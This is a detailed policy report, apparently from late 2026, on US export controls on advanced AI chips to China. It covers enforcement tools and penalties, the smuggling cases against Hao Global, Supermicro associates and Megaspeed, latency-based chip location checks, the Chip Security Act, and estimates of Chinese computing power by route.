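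Restricting servicing could be more effective than restricting new sales, because it would affect machines already in China. A lithography scanner needs spare parts, software updates and engineers who can recalibrate it, and without them a factory's yield drops. Since October 2022 BIS has required US persons, including Americans who work for foreign companies, to get a licence before they support advanced chip factories in China. ASML responded by telling its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. Its Dutch engineers are not US persons, so most of this work depends on Dutch policy.

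### Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC plants in China

Some advanced factories in China belong to companies that the US government wants to protect. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes memory in Wuxi and Dalian, and TSMC makes logic chips in Nanjing. These companies used to have standing US permission to bring in tools without a licence for each shipment.

In August 2025 BIS announced that Samsung and SK Hynix would lose this status at the end of the year, and TSMC disclosed that its Nanjing plant would too. BIS said it intended to license what the existing plants needed to keep running, but not expansion or technology upgrades. The companies then obtained annual approvals for 2026, so the plants need new ones to keep receiving controlled tools in 2027.

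Annual approval gives Washington a regular chance to change the terms, but it makes planning hard for the plants' owners. A memory factory that cannot upgrade will become uncompetitive over time, and its owner may eventually sell it. If the buyer were Chinese, China would gain a working factory with equipment that it could not easily import.

### How many AI chips China can make

Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while SemiAnalysis expected about 805,000. Part of the gap may come from the TSMC dies, which add to what Huawei can ship but not to what Chinese factories can produce. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies across its Ascend range.

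A rough calculation suggests that memory is a tighter limit than logic. Suppose SMIC uses 10,000 wafers a month for Ascend dies and each wafer has room for 80. At a yield of 40%, the figure that the Financial Times reported for Huawei's AI chips in early 2025, a year's production would be:

10,000 × 12 × 80 × 0.4 = 3.84 million working dies

SMIC's assumed wafer output would be enough for 1.92 million Ascend 910Cs, which would need 15.4 million HBM stacks. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 of them. Even if SMIC's output were far lower than assumed, memory would still run out first.

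Huawei's 2026 plan is hard to reconcile with that forecast, because 600,000 Ascend 910Cs need 4.8 million stacks. Huawei may have more foreign memory left than SemiAnalysis thought, or CXMT may have done better. Huawei has also designed its own memory. Its Ascend 950PR, scheduled for early 2026, has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, half that of the 910C, and a TPP of about 8,000, compared with the 910C's 12,500. Huawei can therefore ship more processors by accepting slower ones, so the number of chips alone is a poor measure of how much computing power China gains.

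Mainland prices for H200 servers suggest that demand still exceeds what Chinese factories supply. The November rule will probably worsen the shortage at first. Chinese designers that used TSMC's 7-nanometre process now have to compete with Huawei for capacity at SMIC, and those whose chips use HBM will also compete with Huawei for memory.

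## Finding violations and punishing them

A sale to a front company usually looks lawful on paper. The seller has a named buyer, a delivery address and a signed promise not to reexport, and the violation begins only when the servers leave that address. BIS therefore has to find most violations after the chips have left the United States, often in countries where its agents have no powers of their own. The Justice Department handles cases that may be criminal.

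### How a case starts

Exporters file the buyer, value and classification code of most controlled exports from the United States. Investigators search these filings for patterns, such as a new company that orders far more than its size would suggest. The filings don't cover shipments that never pass through the United States, such as those sent straight from Taiwan to Malaysia. For those, BIS depends on foreign customs data, the manufacturer's records and, since November 2026, applications for licences to ship to the five added countries.

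Other leads come from banks that report suspicious payments to the Treasury, companies that report strange orders, and employees who report their employers. Outsiders find some violations first, as when TechInsights found the TSMC die in Huawei's processor. In 2025 two senators proposed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would give informants 10% to 30% of the resulting fine.

BIS often writes to companies before it accuses anyone. It sends a "red flag" letter to tell a seller that a particular customer may be diverting goods. A seller that keeps supplying that customer without asking questions will find it hard to deny knowledge later. BIS uses an "is informed" letter, such as the one Nvidia received about the H20, to impose a licence requirement on the recipient. It sends a "warning letter" at the end of an investigation, when it believes a company broke the rules but closes the case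 without a penalty.

### Inspections abroad and the staff to do them

BIS can check a buyer before granting a licence, or visit after delivery to see whether the goods are where they should be. An inspector checking AI servers compares the serial numbers in the racks with those on the exporter's invoices. Export control officers at US embassies carry out many of these checks, and agents travel from the United States for others.

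BIS can inspect a company abroad only if the host government allows the visit. In China, the Commerce Ministry arranges and attends inspections, and for years it delayed many of them. Since October 2022, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS has been able to put the company on a warning list, and after another 60 days it can start moving the company to the Entity List.

BIS has very few people for this work. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, reported that a single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. Malaysia alone has 117 approved data-centre projects, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). At two working days per site, one officer would need 234 working days, about a year, to visit each project once.

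Congress gave BIS about $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year, up from $191 million the year before. Besides enforcement, the money pays for writing rules and processing licences, and it covers every controlled product, from machine tools to missile parts. In its latest quarter, Nvidia's data-centre business took in about $235 million every five hours.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

The US government has several ways to act against a violator, and the evidence it needs depends on which one it uses.

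| Measure | Who decides | What the government must show | Maximum consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal conviction | A jury, unless the defendant pleads guilty | A wilful violation, beyond reasonable doubt | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation |
| Administrative penalty | An administrative law judge, subject to review by BIS's head | A violation, as more likely than not | The larger of $374,474 (the January 2025 figure) or twice the transaction's value, per violation, and loss of export privileges |
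| Temporary denial order | BIS's senior enforcement official | That the order is needed to prevent an imminent violation | A trading ban of up to 180 days, which BIS can renew |
| Entity List | A committee of US agencies | Reasonable cause to believe that an organisation acts against US security or foreign policy | A licence requirement with no end date |

A person acts wilfully if they know that their conduct is unlawful, even if they cannot name the regulation. In an administrative case, BIS usually does not have to prove state of mind, so it can fine an honest company that shipped a B200 to Shanghai under the wrong code. But if the rule itself depends on knowledge, as the control on chips for large rentals does, BIS has to prove what the seller knew even to impose a fine.

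Prosecutors often add charges of smuggling, which carries up to ten years in prison. They can also work alongside BIS. In July 2025 the software company Cadence pleaded guilty and agreed to pay more than $140 million to the Justice Department and BIS for selling chip-design tools to a Chinese military university.

A foreign defendant who stays in China may never face an American court. A denial order or an Entity List entry is more effective against such a defendant than an indictment, because it is a warning to suppliers everywhere to stop dealing with them.

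### Fines and voluntary disclosure

The maximum administrative fine for a large sale is twice the transaction's value. BIS reached that limit in February 2026, when the American toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for sending equipment worth $126 million to SMIC through South Korea.

BIS starts from a lower penalty if a company reports its own violation. The table shows the starting penalty for an unlicensed sale of 1,000 H200s at an assumed $30,000 each, or $30 million in total. BIS then adjusts the penalty for factors such as the company's record and cooperation.

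| | The company disclosed the violation | BIS found out another way |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | Up to $15 million | Up to $30 million |
| Egregious case | Up to $30 million | Up to $60 million |

A company reporting a significant violation sends BIS a first notice and then normally has 180 days to complete its account. If the company suspects a crime, it has to disclose that separately to the Justice Department, which generally does not prosecute companies that come forward promptly, cooperate and fix the problem. BIS treats deliberately hiding a significant violation as a reason for a larger fine.

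These incentives work on companies that want to stay in business but have little effect on a front company set up for one order. If a smuggler bought a server with eight H200s for an assumed $300,000 and sold it at the recent mainland price of roughly $850,000, the profit would be $550,000 and the maximum fine $1.7 million. The fine alone would make the trade unprofitable only if the smuggler had at least a 32% chance of paying it (550,000 ÷ 1,700,000). A front company may have no assets left by the time BIS finds it, so prison sentences and seizures are probably better deterrents.

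### The main smuggling cases

Only the first of these cases has produced a public admission of guilt.

| Case | Hardware | Sum | Result or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Texas | H100 and H200 chips | At least $160 million | The company and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
| Two other men in the same investigation | H100 and H200 chips | Part of the same network, according to prosecutors | Prosecutors announced charges in December 2025 |
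| Supermicro servers, New York | Servers with Nvidia chips | About $2.5 billion in sales, of which prosecutors say at least $510 million went to China in spring 2025 | Prosecutors charged three men in March 2026 |
| Singapore fraud case | Dell and Supermicro servers | About $390 million | Prosecutors charged three men in February 2025 |
| Megaspeed | Nvidia chips | At least $7.5 billion | Under investigation |

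In the Texas case, Hao Global and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, admitted that they had exported or tried to export the chips between October 2024 and May 2025 using false paperwork. Investigators traced more than $50 million in payments from China and seized over $50 million in chips and cash. The Justice Department announced the case on 8 December 2025, the day President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China. The policy change gave Hsu an argument for a lighter sentence, because the government was now willing to let approved Chinese buyers have the same chip. It was not a defence, because exporters still needed a licence and Hsu had none.

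In the New York case, prosecutors accuse Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro, and two others of selling servers to a Southeast Asian company that they knew would send many of them to China. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro itself. According to the indictment, the group set out dummy servers for auditors to inspect in place of the real ones. If prosecutors prove this, it will show that an inspector who only counts machines can approve a site after the real servers are gone. To detect the swap, inspectors would have to switch the machines on and check the chips inside.

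Singapore's prosecutors charged the three men with fraud, accusing them of deceiving server suppliers about who would ultimately use the equipment. Singapore's law minister said the equipment had gone on to Malaysia. The court adjourned the case several times in 2025 while prosecutors waited for information, some of it from abroad. The charge reflects Singapore's position that it need not enforce another country's unilateral export controls but will act against companies that lie. To win such a case, prosecutors must prove the deception but not that the servers reached China.

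### Megaspeed and Nvidia

The allegations against Megaspeed, which separated from a Chinese games company in 2023, involve the largest sum. Rogelberg reports that it is suspected of funnelling at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. News coverage often mixes up two kinds of conduct. Megaspeed broke the rules if it sent advanced chips to China without a licence, but keeping them in Southeast Asia and renting them to Chinese companies was probably lawful before November 2026, unless it had really bought them for those companies.

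Singapore's police confirmed in October 2025 that they were investigating Megaspeed, and the US Commerce Department was also looking into the company. Nvidia said then that it had found no sign of diversion. The Justice Department's inquiry was still open on 12 November 2026, according to the technology analyst Nick Patience. Malaysia has since begun a broader investigation into alleged re-exports. By early December, no court or agency had publicly found that Megaspeed diverted chips. The company says it takes its duty to comply with US export law "extremely seriously", according to a 2026 Associated Press report.

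The case became a political crisis in late October 2026, when the New York Times began to report on Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. She is suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, but no public finding has established this. Nvidia's board at first kept Jensen Huang as chief executive, but he resigned on 12 November after reports of another affair, with an Nvidia employee. Daily Maverick's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026), a Reuters report, describes calls from both parties in Congress for tighter limits on China's access to chips. BIS released the remote-access rule three days later.

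Nvidia's board voted unanimously on 23 November to reinstate Huang after eleven days out of the job. Nvidia said that senior US officials had given it confidence that his return posed no national security risk. A committee of independent directors is continuing its investigation. President Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang and urged Nvidia to continue reviewing its export compliance, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026). Trump's statement puts prosecutors in an awkward position, because they answer to him and he has publicly vouched for the head of Megaspeed's supplier. It does not clear Megaspeed or Nvidia's sales to the company.

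House lawmakers questioned Huang for more than 11 hours on 1 December. Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026) in *Jensen Huang hearing*. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

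Huang (2026) told the senators in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips and that he had never given Alice Huang confidential information. He also said he believed that Nvidia "has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting" them to China. These statements do not settle the legal question, because knowledge under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability of diversion. Investigators will therefore want to know which warning signs Nvidia's staff saw in Megaspeed's orders and how they responded.

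Senators from both parties were hostile when Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee. In their opening statements, the chairman, Tim Scott, demanded that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter, and Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying to justify sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Nvidia has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has formed a committee on national security and export controls.

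### Measuring how far away a chip is

Huang also told the Senate that Nvidia had deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling. Reuters had reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software, starting with the Blackwell generation, that could estimate a chip's location from how quickly it responded to a server.

In a secure version of this method, a trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server checks the signature, which shows that the right chip answered, and measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, so:

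greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to a distance of at most 150 kilometres, or about 100 through optical fibre, where light is a third slower.

If a chip that should be in Johor, just across the strait from Singapore, were in Shenzhen instead, it would be about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A signal from a server in Singapore would then take at least 17 milliseconds to reach the chip and return (2 × 2,600 km ÷ 300 km per millisecond), and at least 26 through fibre.

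| Round trip to a server in Singapore | Greatest possible distance | Could the chip be in Johor? | Could it be in Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 300 km | Yes | No |
| 13 milliseconds | 1,950 km | Yes | No |
| 30 milliseconds | 4,500 km | Yes | Yes |

A fast reply can prove that the chip is not in China, but a slow one is inconclusive because a busy network or an indirect cable route can delay a reply from Johor by 30 milliseconds. Delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so the server can repeat the test and keep the fastest result.

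The time the chip takes to sign the number also increases its possible distance from the server. If signing takes five milliseconds, that distance grows by 750 kilometres. This hardly matters for a chip in Johor, but Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border. To show that a chip in Hanoi is not in China, a nearby server would have to receive its answer in well under a millisecond.

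The method has other limits. A chip that does not answer may be stolen, broken, switched off or on a network without internet access. Someone who extracted the chip's secret key could answer from another place. The test also cannot identify who is using the chip. And a smuggler will not install the software if it is optional, so a missing answer would mean little unless the seller made installation a condition of sale.

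### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of verification. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and it is now part of the negotiated text of the annual defence bill (AIAIAI.FYI, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*, 2026), which the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on 8 December. According to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), the bill was due before the House Rules Committee the next day and then goes to both chambers for final votes. Tim Scott endorsed the chip measures on 3 December, which removed a possible obstacle in the Senate (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026, quoting Politico).

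The House Foreign Affairs Committee's March 2026 version of the bill would give Commerce up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips exported, reexported or transferred abroad. On that wording, a chip already in a foreign data centre would not need a mechanism until it was moved or transferred. The mechanism would have to allow, as far as practicable, reliable verification of whether the chip has been illegally diverted.

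Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections and company attestations as alternatives to a location signal. Attestations would add little, because a company that lies to its supplier will also lie on a form. Rehman, writing as a layperson, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, when only random or short-notice ones would stop a company from preparing. The dummy servers alleged in the New York case support this criticism.

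The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's own software makes it hard to argue that the basic idea is infeasible, but the bill's supporters still have to show that the idea works on a million chips whose owners may not cooperate.

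Nvidia has argued since 2025 that secret controls in chips would give hackers a way in, and China's internet regulator mentioned American tracking proposals when it summoned the company over the H20. Supporters of tracking can reply that a chip only needs to sign a number for a server, which does not need to read the customer's data or be able to switch the chip off, and that outside experts can inspect the code. Some risk remains, since any added software can contain errors. A database of every cluster's location and chip count would also interest foreign spies. Nvidia could reduce that risk by keeping the records itself and giving BIS only the cases that need investigation.

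The technical requirements are small. If a million chips each exchanged 10 kilobytes a day with a server, the total would be 3.65 terabytes a year, which fits on one hard drive. Following up on the results would take more work. If one chip in a thousand failed to answer on a given day, someone would have to account for 1,000 chips, most of them probably broken or switched off. Manufacturers could handle the easy cases, but BIS would need more investigators for the rest.

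Some buyers may also prefer a chip that does not report its location. Few alternatives now match Nvidia's best products, so the lost sales would probably be modest, but they could grow as Huawei's chips improve.

### What is different about a rental

Location checks do not detect an unlicensed rental. A data centre in Johor with 2,000 H200s might rent 800 of them to a company in Hangzhou without a licence. An inspector would find every chip in its rack with the right serial number, and each chip would respond to a server in Singapore within two milliseconds. Customs officers would have nothing to stop, because no goods would leave the building.

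The evidence is in contracts, payment records and the logs that show which customer could use which chips. BIS has to show that the total exceeded 12,000,000 aggregate TPP at some moment, which may require logs from a particular day several months earlier. The operator holds those logs and can delete them far more easily than a smuggler can hide a warehouse of servers. It can also claim that the customer was running a recommender system.

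An operator with no American business can ignore a US subpoena. BIS's main leverage is the operator's need for more chips. When BIS grants a licence, it can require the operator to keep logs and show them to inspectors, but this doesn't reach operators that never applied. Payments in dollars usually pass through American banks, which must answer subpoenas. Employees may report their employer, and Chinese labs sometimes publish the number and type of chips they used to train a model, as DeepSeek did. If a lab describes a larger cluster than it is known to have, investigators have a reason to look for a company renting it the chips.

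### Pressure on other governments

American agents cannot search a warehouse in Malaysia on their own authority, so enforcement depends on local police and customs. BIS has used threats to try to get their help. It may take trade measures against countries that "tolerate evasion" of the November rule, and it may put foreigners involved in such activities on the Entity List or temporarily prohibit exports to them.

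Measures against the people involved in smuggling are easier to justify than penalties on a whole country, which would also hurt its honest companies. A government that doesn't tolerate smuggling can still fail to stop it because it lacks the staff or the records. If BIS punished such governments in the same way as those that tolerate smuggling, the cooperative ones would have less reason to admit what they do not know.

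Singapore can already cite the fraud case and the Megaspeed investigation, and it is discussing continued access to American technology with Washington. Malaysia has more at stake in data centres. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the country has attracted nearly $100 billion of investment in them since 2021. In his first response, on 18 November, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that operators should comply. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) adds that he wanted Washington to explain the licensing requirements and how the rule treats data-centre services for third parties.

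The next day, a deputy minister told parliament that Malaysia would review chip shipments with the help of customs and enforcement agencies (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit, with 30 days' notice, to export or tranship advanced American AI chips. To catch exporters who don't apply for one, officials need to know who had the chips in the first place.

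On 1 December Johari told parliament that Malaysia lacked proper records of who buys the chips and had asked the United States for the importers' names (The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026)). The US government will collect many of these names in licence applications. US law keeps them confidential unless the commerce secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest, but helping Malaysia catch smugglers would be a strong reason to release them.

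Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim limited the cooperation on the same day, accepting the rule for American companies but rejecting restrictions on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). BIS wants nearly the reverse, since its new licence requirement for Malaysia exempts American-owned data centres but not local or Chinese ones. Malaysia cannot waive a US licence requirement, but it can decline to investigate companies that break one. Zafrul Abdul Aziz, a former trade minister, expects little effect on the country in the short term, according to Malaysiakini's *US licensing rules for Nvidia chips unlikely to affect Malaysia* (2026).

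Even if Southeast Asia cooperated fully, smugglers would have other routes. Konstantin Pilz, who studies China's access to chips, told Rogelberg that smuggling networks will probably have to shift to Japan, Taiwan and Europe. Those governments have their own export control agencies and more experience with American requests. However, exporters can send a B200 to most buyers there without a US licence, so BIS will often have no application to examine before the chips leave.

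## How much computing power Chinese companies get, and by which routes

A December 2026 report that Konstantin Pilz co-wrote for the Center for Technology and Statecraft lists six routes by which Chinese companies get AI computing power. They can import chips legally, buy smuggled ones, own chips abroad through subsidiaries, rent them in third countries, rent them in the United States, or use chips made in China. Renting in third countries probably supplies the most computing power now, but every estimate is uncertain, and the high estimate for a single route can be twenty times the low one.

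### Comparing different chips

Researchers usually convert chips into "H100 equivalents". ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, as does the research institute Epoch AI. An H200 counts as one, an H20 as 0.15, and a GPU in a GB300 system as about 2.5.

Like TPP, the unit ignores memory, so it understates what an H20 is worth to a company that mainly generates long answers.

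The rows of the table below cannot be added together, because some count chips accumulated over several years and others cover only a single year or quarter.

| Route | Central figure (H100 equivalents) | Range | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental in third countries | About 1 million | – | Chips rented by the end of 2026, inferred from the US figure |
| Smuggling | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | All chips smuggled through 2025 |
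| Chinese-made chips | – | 160,000 to 400,000 | Huawei's expected output in 2026 |
| Rental in the United States | 150,000 | 25,000 to 500,000 | ByteDance's rentals by the end of 2026 |
| Licensed imports | 80,000 | – | Nvidia's licensed sales from late July to late October 2026 |
| Chips owned by subsidiaries abroad | Unknown | – | – |

### Rented chips

The Center attributes 13% of China's remote access to data centres in the United States, and ByteDance accounts for most of that share. Rogelberg reports that the Center estimates ByteDance will be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips from American cloud companies by the end of 2026. The Center's range is 10,000 to 200,000.

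Taking the GPU in a GB300 system as the top Blackwell chip, with a TPP of 60,000, the central figure is:

60,000 × 60,000 = 3.6 billion aggregate TPP

The central estimate is 300 times the remote-access rule's threshold of 12,000,000, the low estimate is 50 times the threshold, and the high estimate is 1,000 times. The threshold does not apply to these rentals because the chips are in the United States. If ByteDance rents GB200 systems and the Center compares chips by their 8-bit speed, the central estimate falls to 2.4 billion, or 200 times the threshold.

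The 13% share is very uncertain. If ByteDance's 60,000 chips were the whole US share, Chinese companies would be renting the equivalent of about 400,000 top Blackwell chips in other countries (60,000 × 87 ÷ 13). With that number fixed, the US share would be about 2% at the bottom of the Center's range for ByteDance and 33% at the top.

According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, researchers know reasonably well how many chips China makes and buys, but not how much computing power it rents from cloud providers. Rentals are hard to count because cloud companies seldom name their customers, and a contract's value does not show which chips it covers or when they will arrive.

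Other estimates are similar. The 400,000 chips implied by the Center's figures equal about 1 million H100s. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying the South China Morning Post, gives 1 million H100 equivalents for all of China's remote access in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. SemiAnalysis has described ByteDance as Oracle's largest customer, with a cluster in Southeast Asia that might reach the equivalent of 250,000 top Blackwell chips in the summer of 2026. That one cluster would then make up more than 60% of the implied total outside the United States. Either ByteDance dominates these rentals too, or the implied total is too low, as it would be if other companies rent a large part of the American share.

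The forecasts differ more. SemiAnalysis expects large Chinese cloud companies' leasing of overseas data centres to double between 2026 and 2029, a much slower rise than ServerNews reports. The difference may be partly due to timing, since ServerNews published its figures in October, before BIS restricted rentals, and SemiAnalysis published in December. The two forecasts may also measure different things. Companies usually lease data centres by the megawatt, and each new generation of chips does more computing per megawatt, so computing power can grow faster than leased capacity.

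SemiAnalysis also expects Chinese investment in the use of American data centres to reach tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2026. That total may cover several years of use, since cloud customers often commit to several years at once. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, 60,000 chips would cost about $2.1 billion a year, while a five-year commitment of $20 billion would pay for about 114,000 chips, which is within the Center's range.

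A few contracts are public. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Those chips have an aggregate TPP of 540 million, 45 times the threshold. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity there for five to seven years, so BIS's decisions on existing rentals will affect computing power that these companies expected to have into the 2030s.

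Nvidia had begun to limit rentals of overseas cloud GPUs to Chinese customers before BIS did. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that the company's cloud partners faced a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of all AI computing power in China.

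Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many chips had been smuggled into China. On the export side, its researchers added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to about 280,000 H100 equivalents. They then lowered this figure to allow for false or exaggerated claims and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. On the Chinese side, they multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each handled. For 2024 they assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The median estimate was 530,000 from the export side and 700,000 from the Chinese side.

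The result depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had found between 10% and 80% of smuggled chips, with a median of 25%. If 200,000 of the detected chips reached China, the total would be 250,000 at the highest detection rate and 2 million at the lowest. Nobody can observe this rate directly, and Epoch AI based its assumption partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

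Two unproven cases account for nearly 90% of the computing power in the allegations: the Supermicro indictment, at about 141,000 H100 equivalents, and Megaspeed, at about 111,000. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and the Megaspeed figure is based on that difference. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the missing chips went to China.

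Earlier estimates of smuggling were somewhat lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Aqib Zakaria, a ChinaTalk analyst, extended that work and estimated 378,000 chips through 2025, compared with Epoch AI's 466,000. The difference is larger in H100 equivalents (452,000 compared with 663,000) because Epoch AI assumed that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from the faster Blackwell generation.

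The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because they are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its model of the Chinese market from CNAS. Epoch AI also thanks Zakaria, Pilz and the CNAS researchers for feedback.

Trade records provide a separate check on Epoch AI's estimate. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggled servers can appear in Chinese records because selling them is legal in China. At an assumed $300,000 for a server with eight chips, the $3.2 billion gap would equal about 85,000 chips. That is far below Epoch AI's estimate, but it covers only Malaysia. Some of the gap may have an innocent cause, such as the two customs services classifying the same goods differently.

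Some of the buyers are public bodies. The research group C4ADS (2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to identify how restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users, and the routes it lists include direct purchases by universities and research institutes.

Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is roughly fair globally, since Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI chips. But the same quantity matters a great deal to China, which has far fewer chips.

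### Chips owned by subsidiaries abroad

A server that a Chinese company's subsidiary owns in Malaysia is easy to miss because it is neither in China nor rented. The headquarters test has required a licence for such purchases since 2023, but some purchases may have gone ahead without one during the year when exporters were unsure whether the test still applied.

It can also be hard to tell who owns the chips. The GPUs that Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites count as rented if Megaspeed is a Singaporean company serving Chinese customers. If investigators concluded that its ultimate parent was in China, they would count under this route instead, and most of them could have needed a licence when Megaspeed bought them.

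### Legal imports and Chinese-made chips

In 2024 suppliers legally delivered about a million Nvidia chips to China, while Huawei made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Most of the Nvidia chips were H800s and H20s. China imported almost $18 billion of H20s before the April 2025 restriction, but together those chips had only the arithmetic speed of about 220,000 H100s.

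Licensed sales have added little to Chinese companies' computing power so far. Nvidia's licensed sales in its latest quarter were equivalent to about 80,000 H200s. Washington has reportedly capped licences at 75,000 H200s per customer, so the ten approved companies could buy up to 750,000 between them. China's ceiling is reportedly much lower, at fewer than 200,000.

Purchases that need no licence could be larger. Chinese companies have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards. If Nvidia relies on the exclusion for chips not made for data centres, each card must have a TPP below 4,800. Three million cards would then have an aggregate TPP of less than 14.4 billion, which is the total for about 910,000 H200s. The cards would be less useful than that many H200s for training large models, which depends on fast links between chips. Nvidia also may not deliver them all, and Downing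 says these cards are running short too.

Estimates of Chinese production agree more closely than estimates of smuggling or rentals. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026. Huawei's reported plan for 600,000 Ascend 910Cs fits this range, since those chips would have the same total TPP as 125,000 GB300 GPUs, which belong to the same generation as the B300.

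The institute puts Huawei's output at 1% to 2% of American production, while Epoch AI puts it below 4% of Nvidia's. These estimates are compatible, partly because American production includes chips from companies other than Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share to fall to around 1% by 2028 if the company cannot get foreign memory.

### Compared with the United States

Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including Chinese-made chips.

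The ratio is based on where the chips are, not who uses them. ByteDance's rentals in Virginia would count as American, and Tencent's in Japan as Japanese. Renting abroad narrows the gap between the computing power that American and Chinese companies can use, but American companies also run many data centres abroad, which widens it.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

According to Feith, executives at Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have said openly that a lack of advanced chips is the main thing holding them back. Executives whose models trail American ones have a reason to blame the hardware, so the companies' actions are better evidence of a shortage. The companies would have little reason to sign long contracts abroad or order millions of graphics cards if they had enough chips.

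It is less clear how much the shortage has set back their models. In spring 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year. In July 2026, Moonshot claimed that its Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), described it more modestly as the most capable Chinese model and probably the best whose weights anyone can download. By November, Dan Wang's *America and China*, published by Freedom Frequency, put the American lead at six to nine months. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) also gave nine months as the possible upper end.

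A lead of six to nine months is shorter than the difference in computing power would suggest. If leading developers quadruple the computing power used for their largest training runs each year, a sevenfold advantage would be worth almost 17 months. The comparison is crude, since developers in both countries use many of their chips for other things, but it implies that Chinese developers make up part of the shortfall in other ways.

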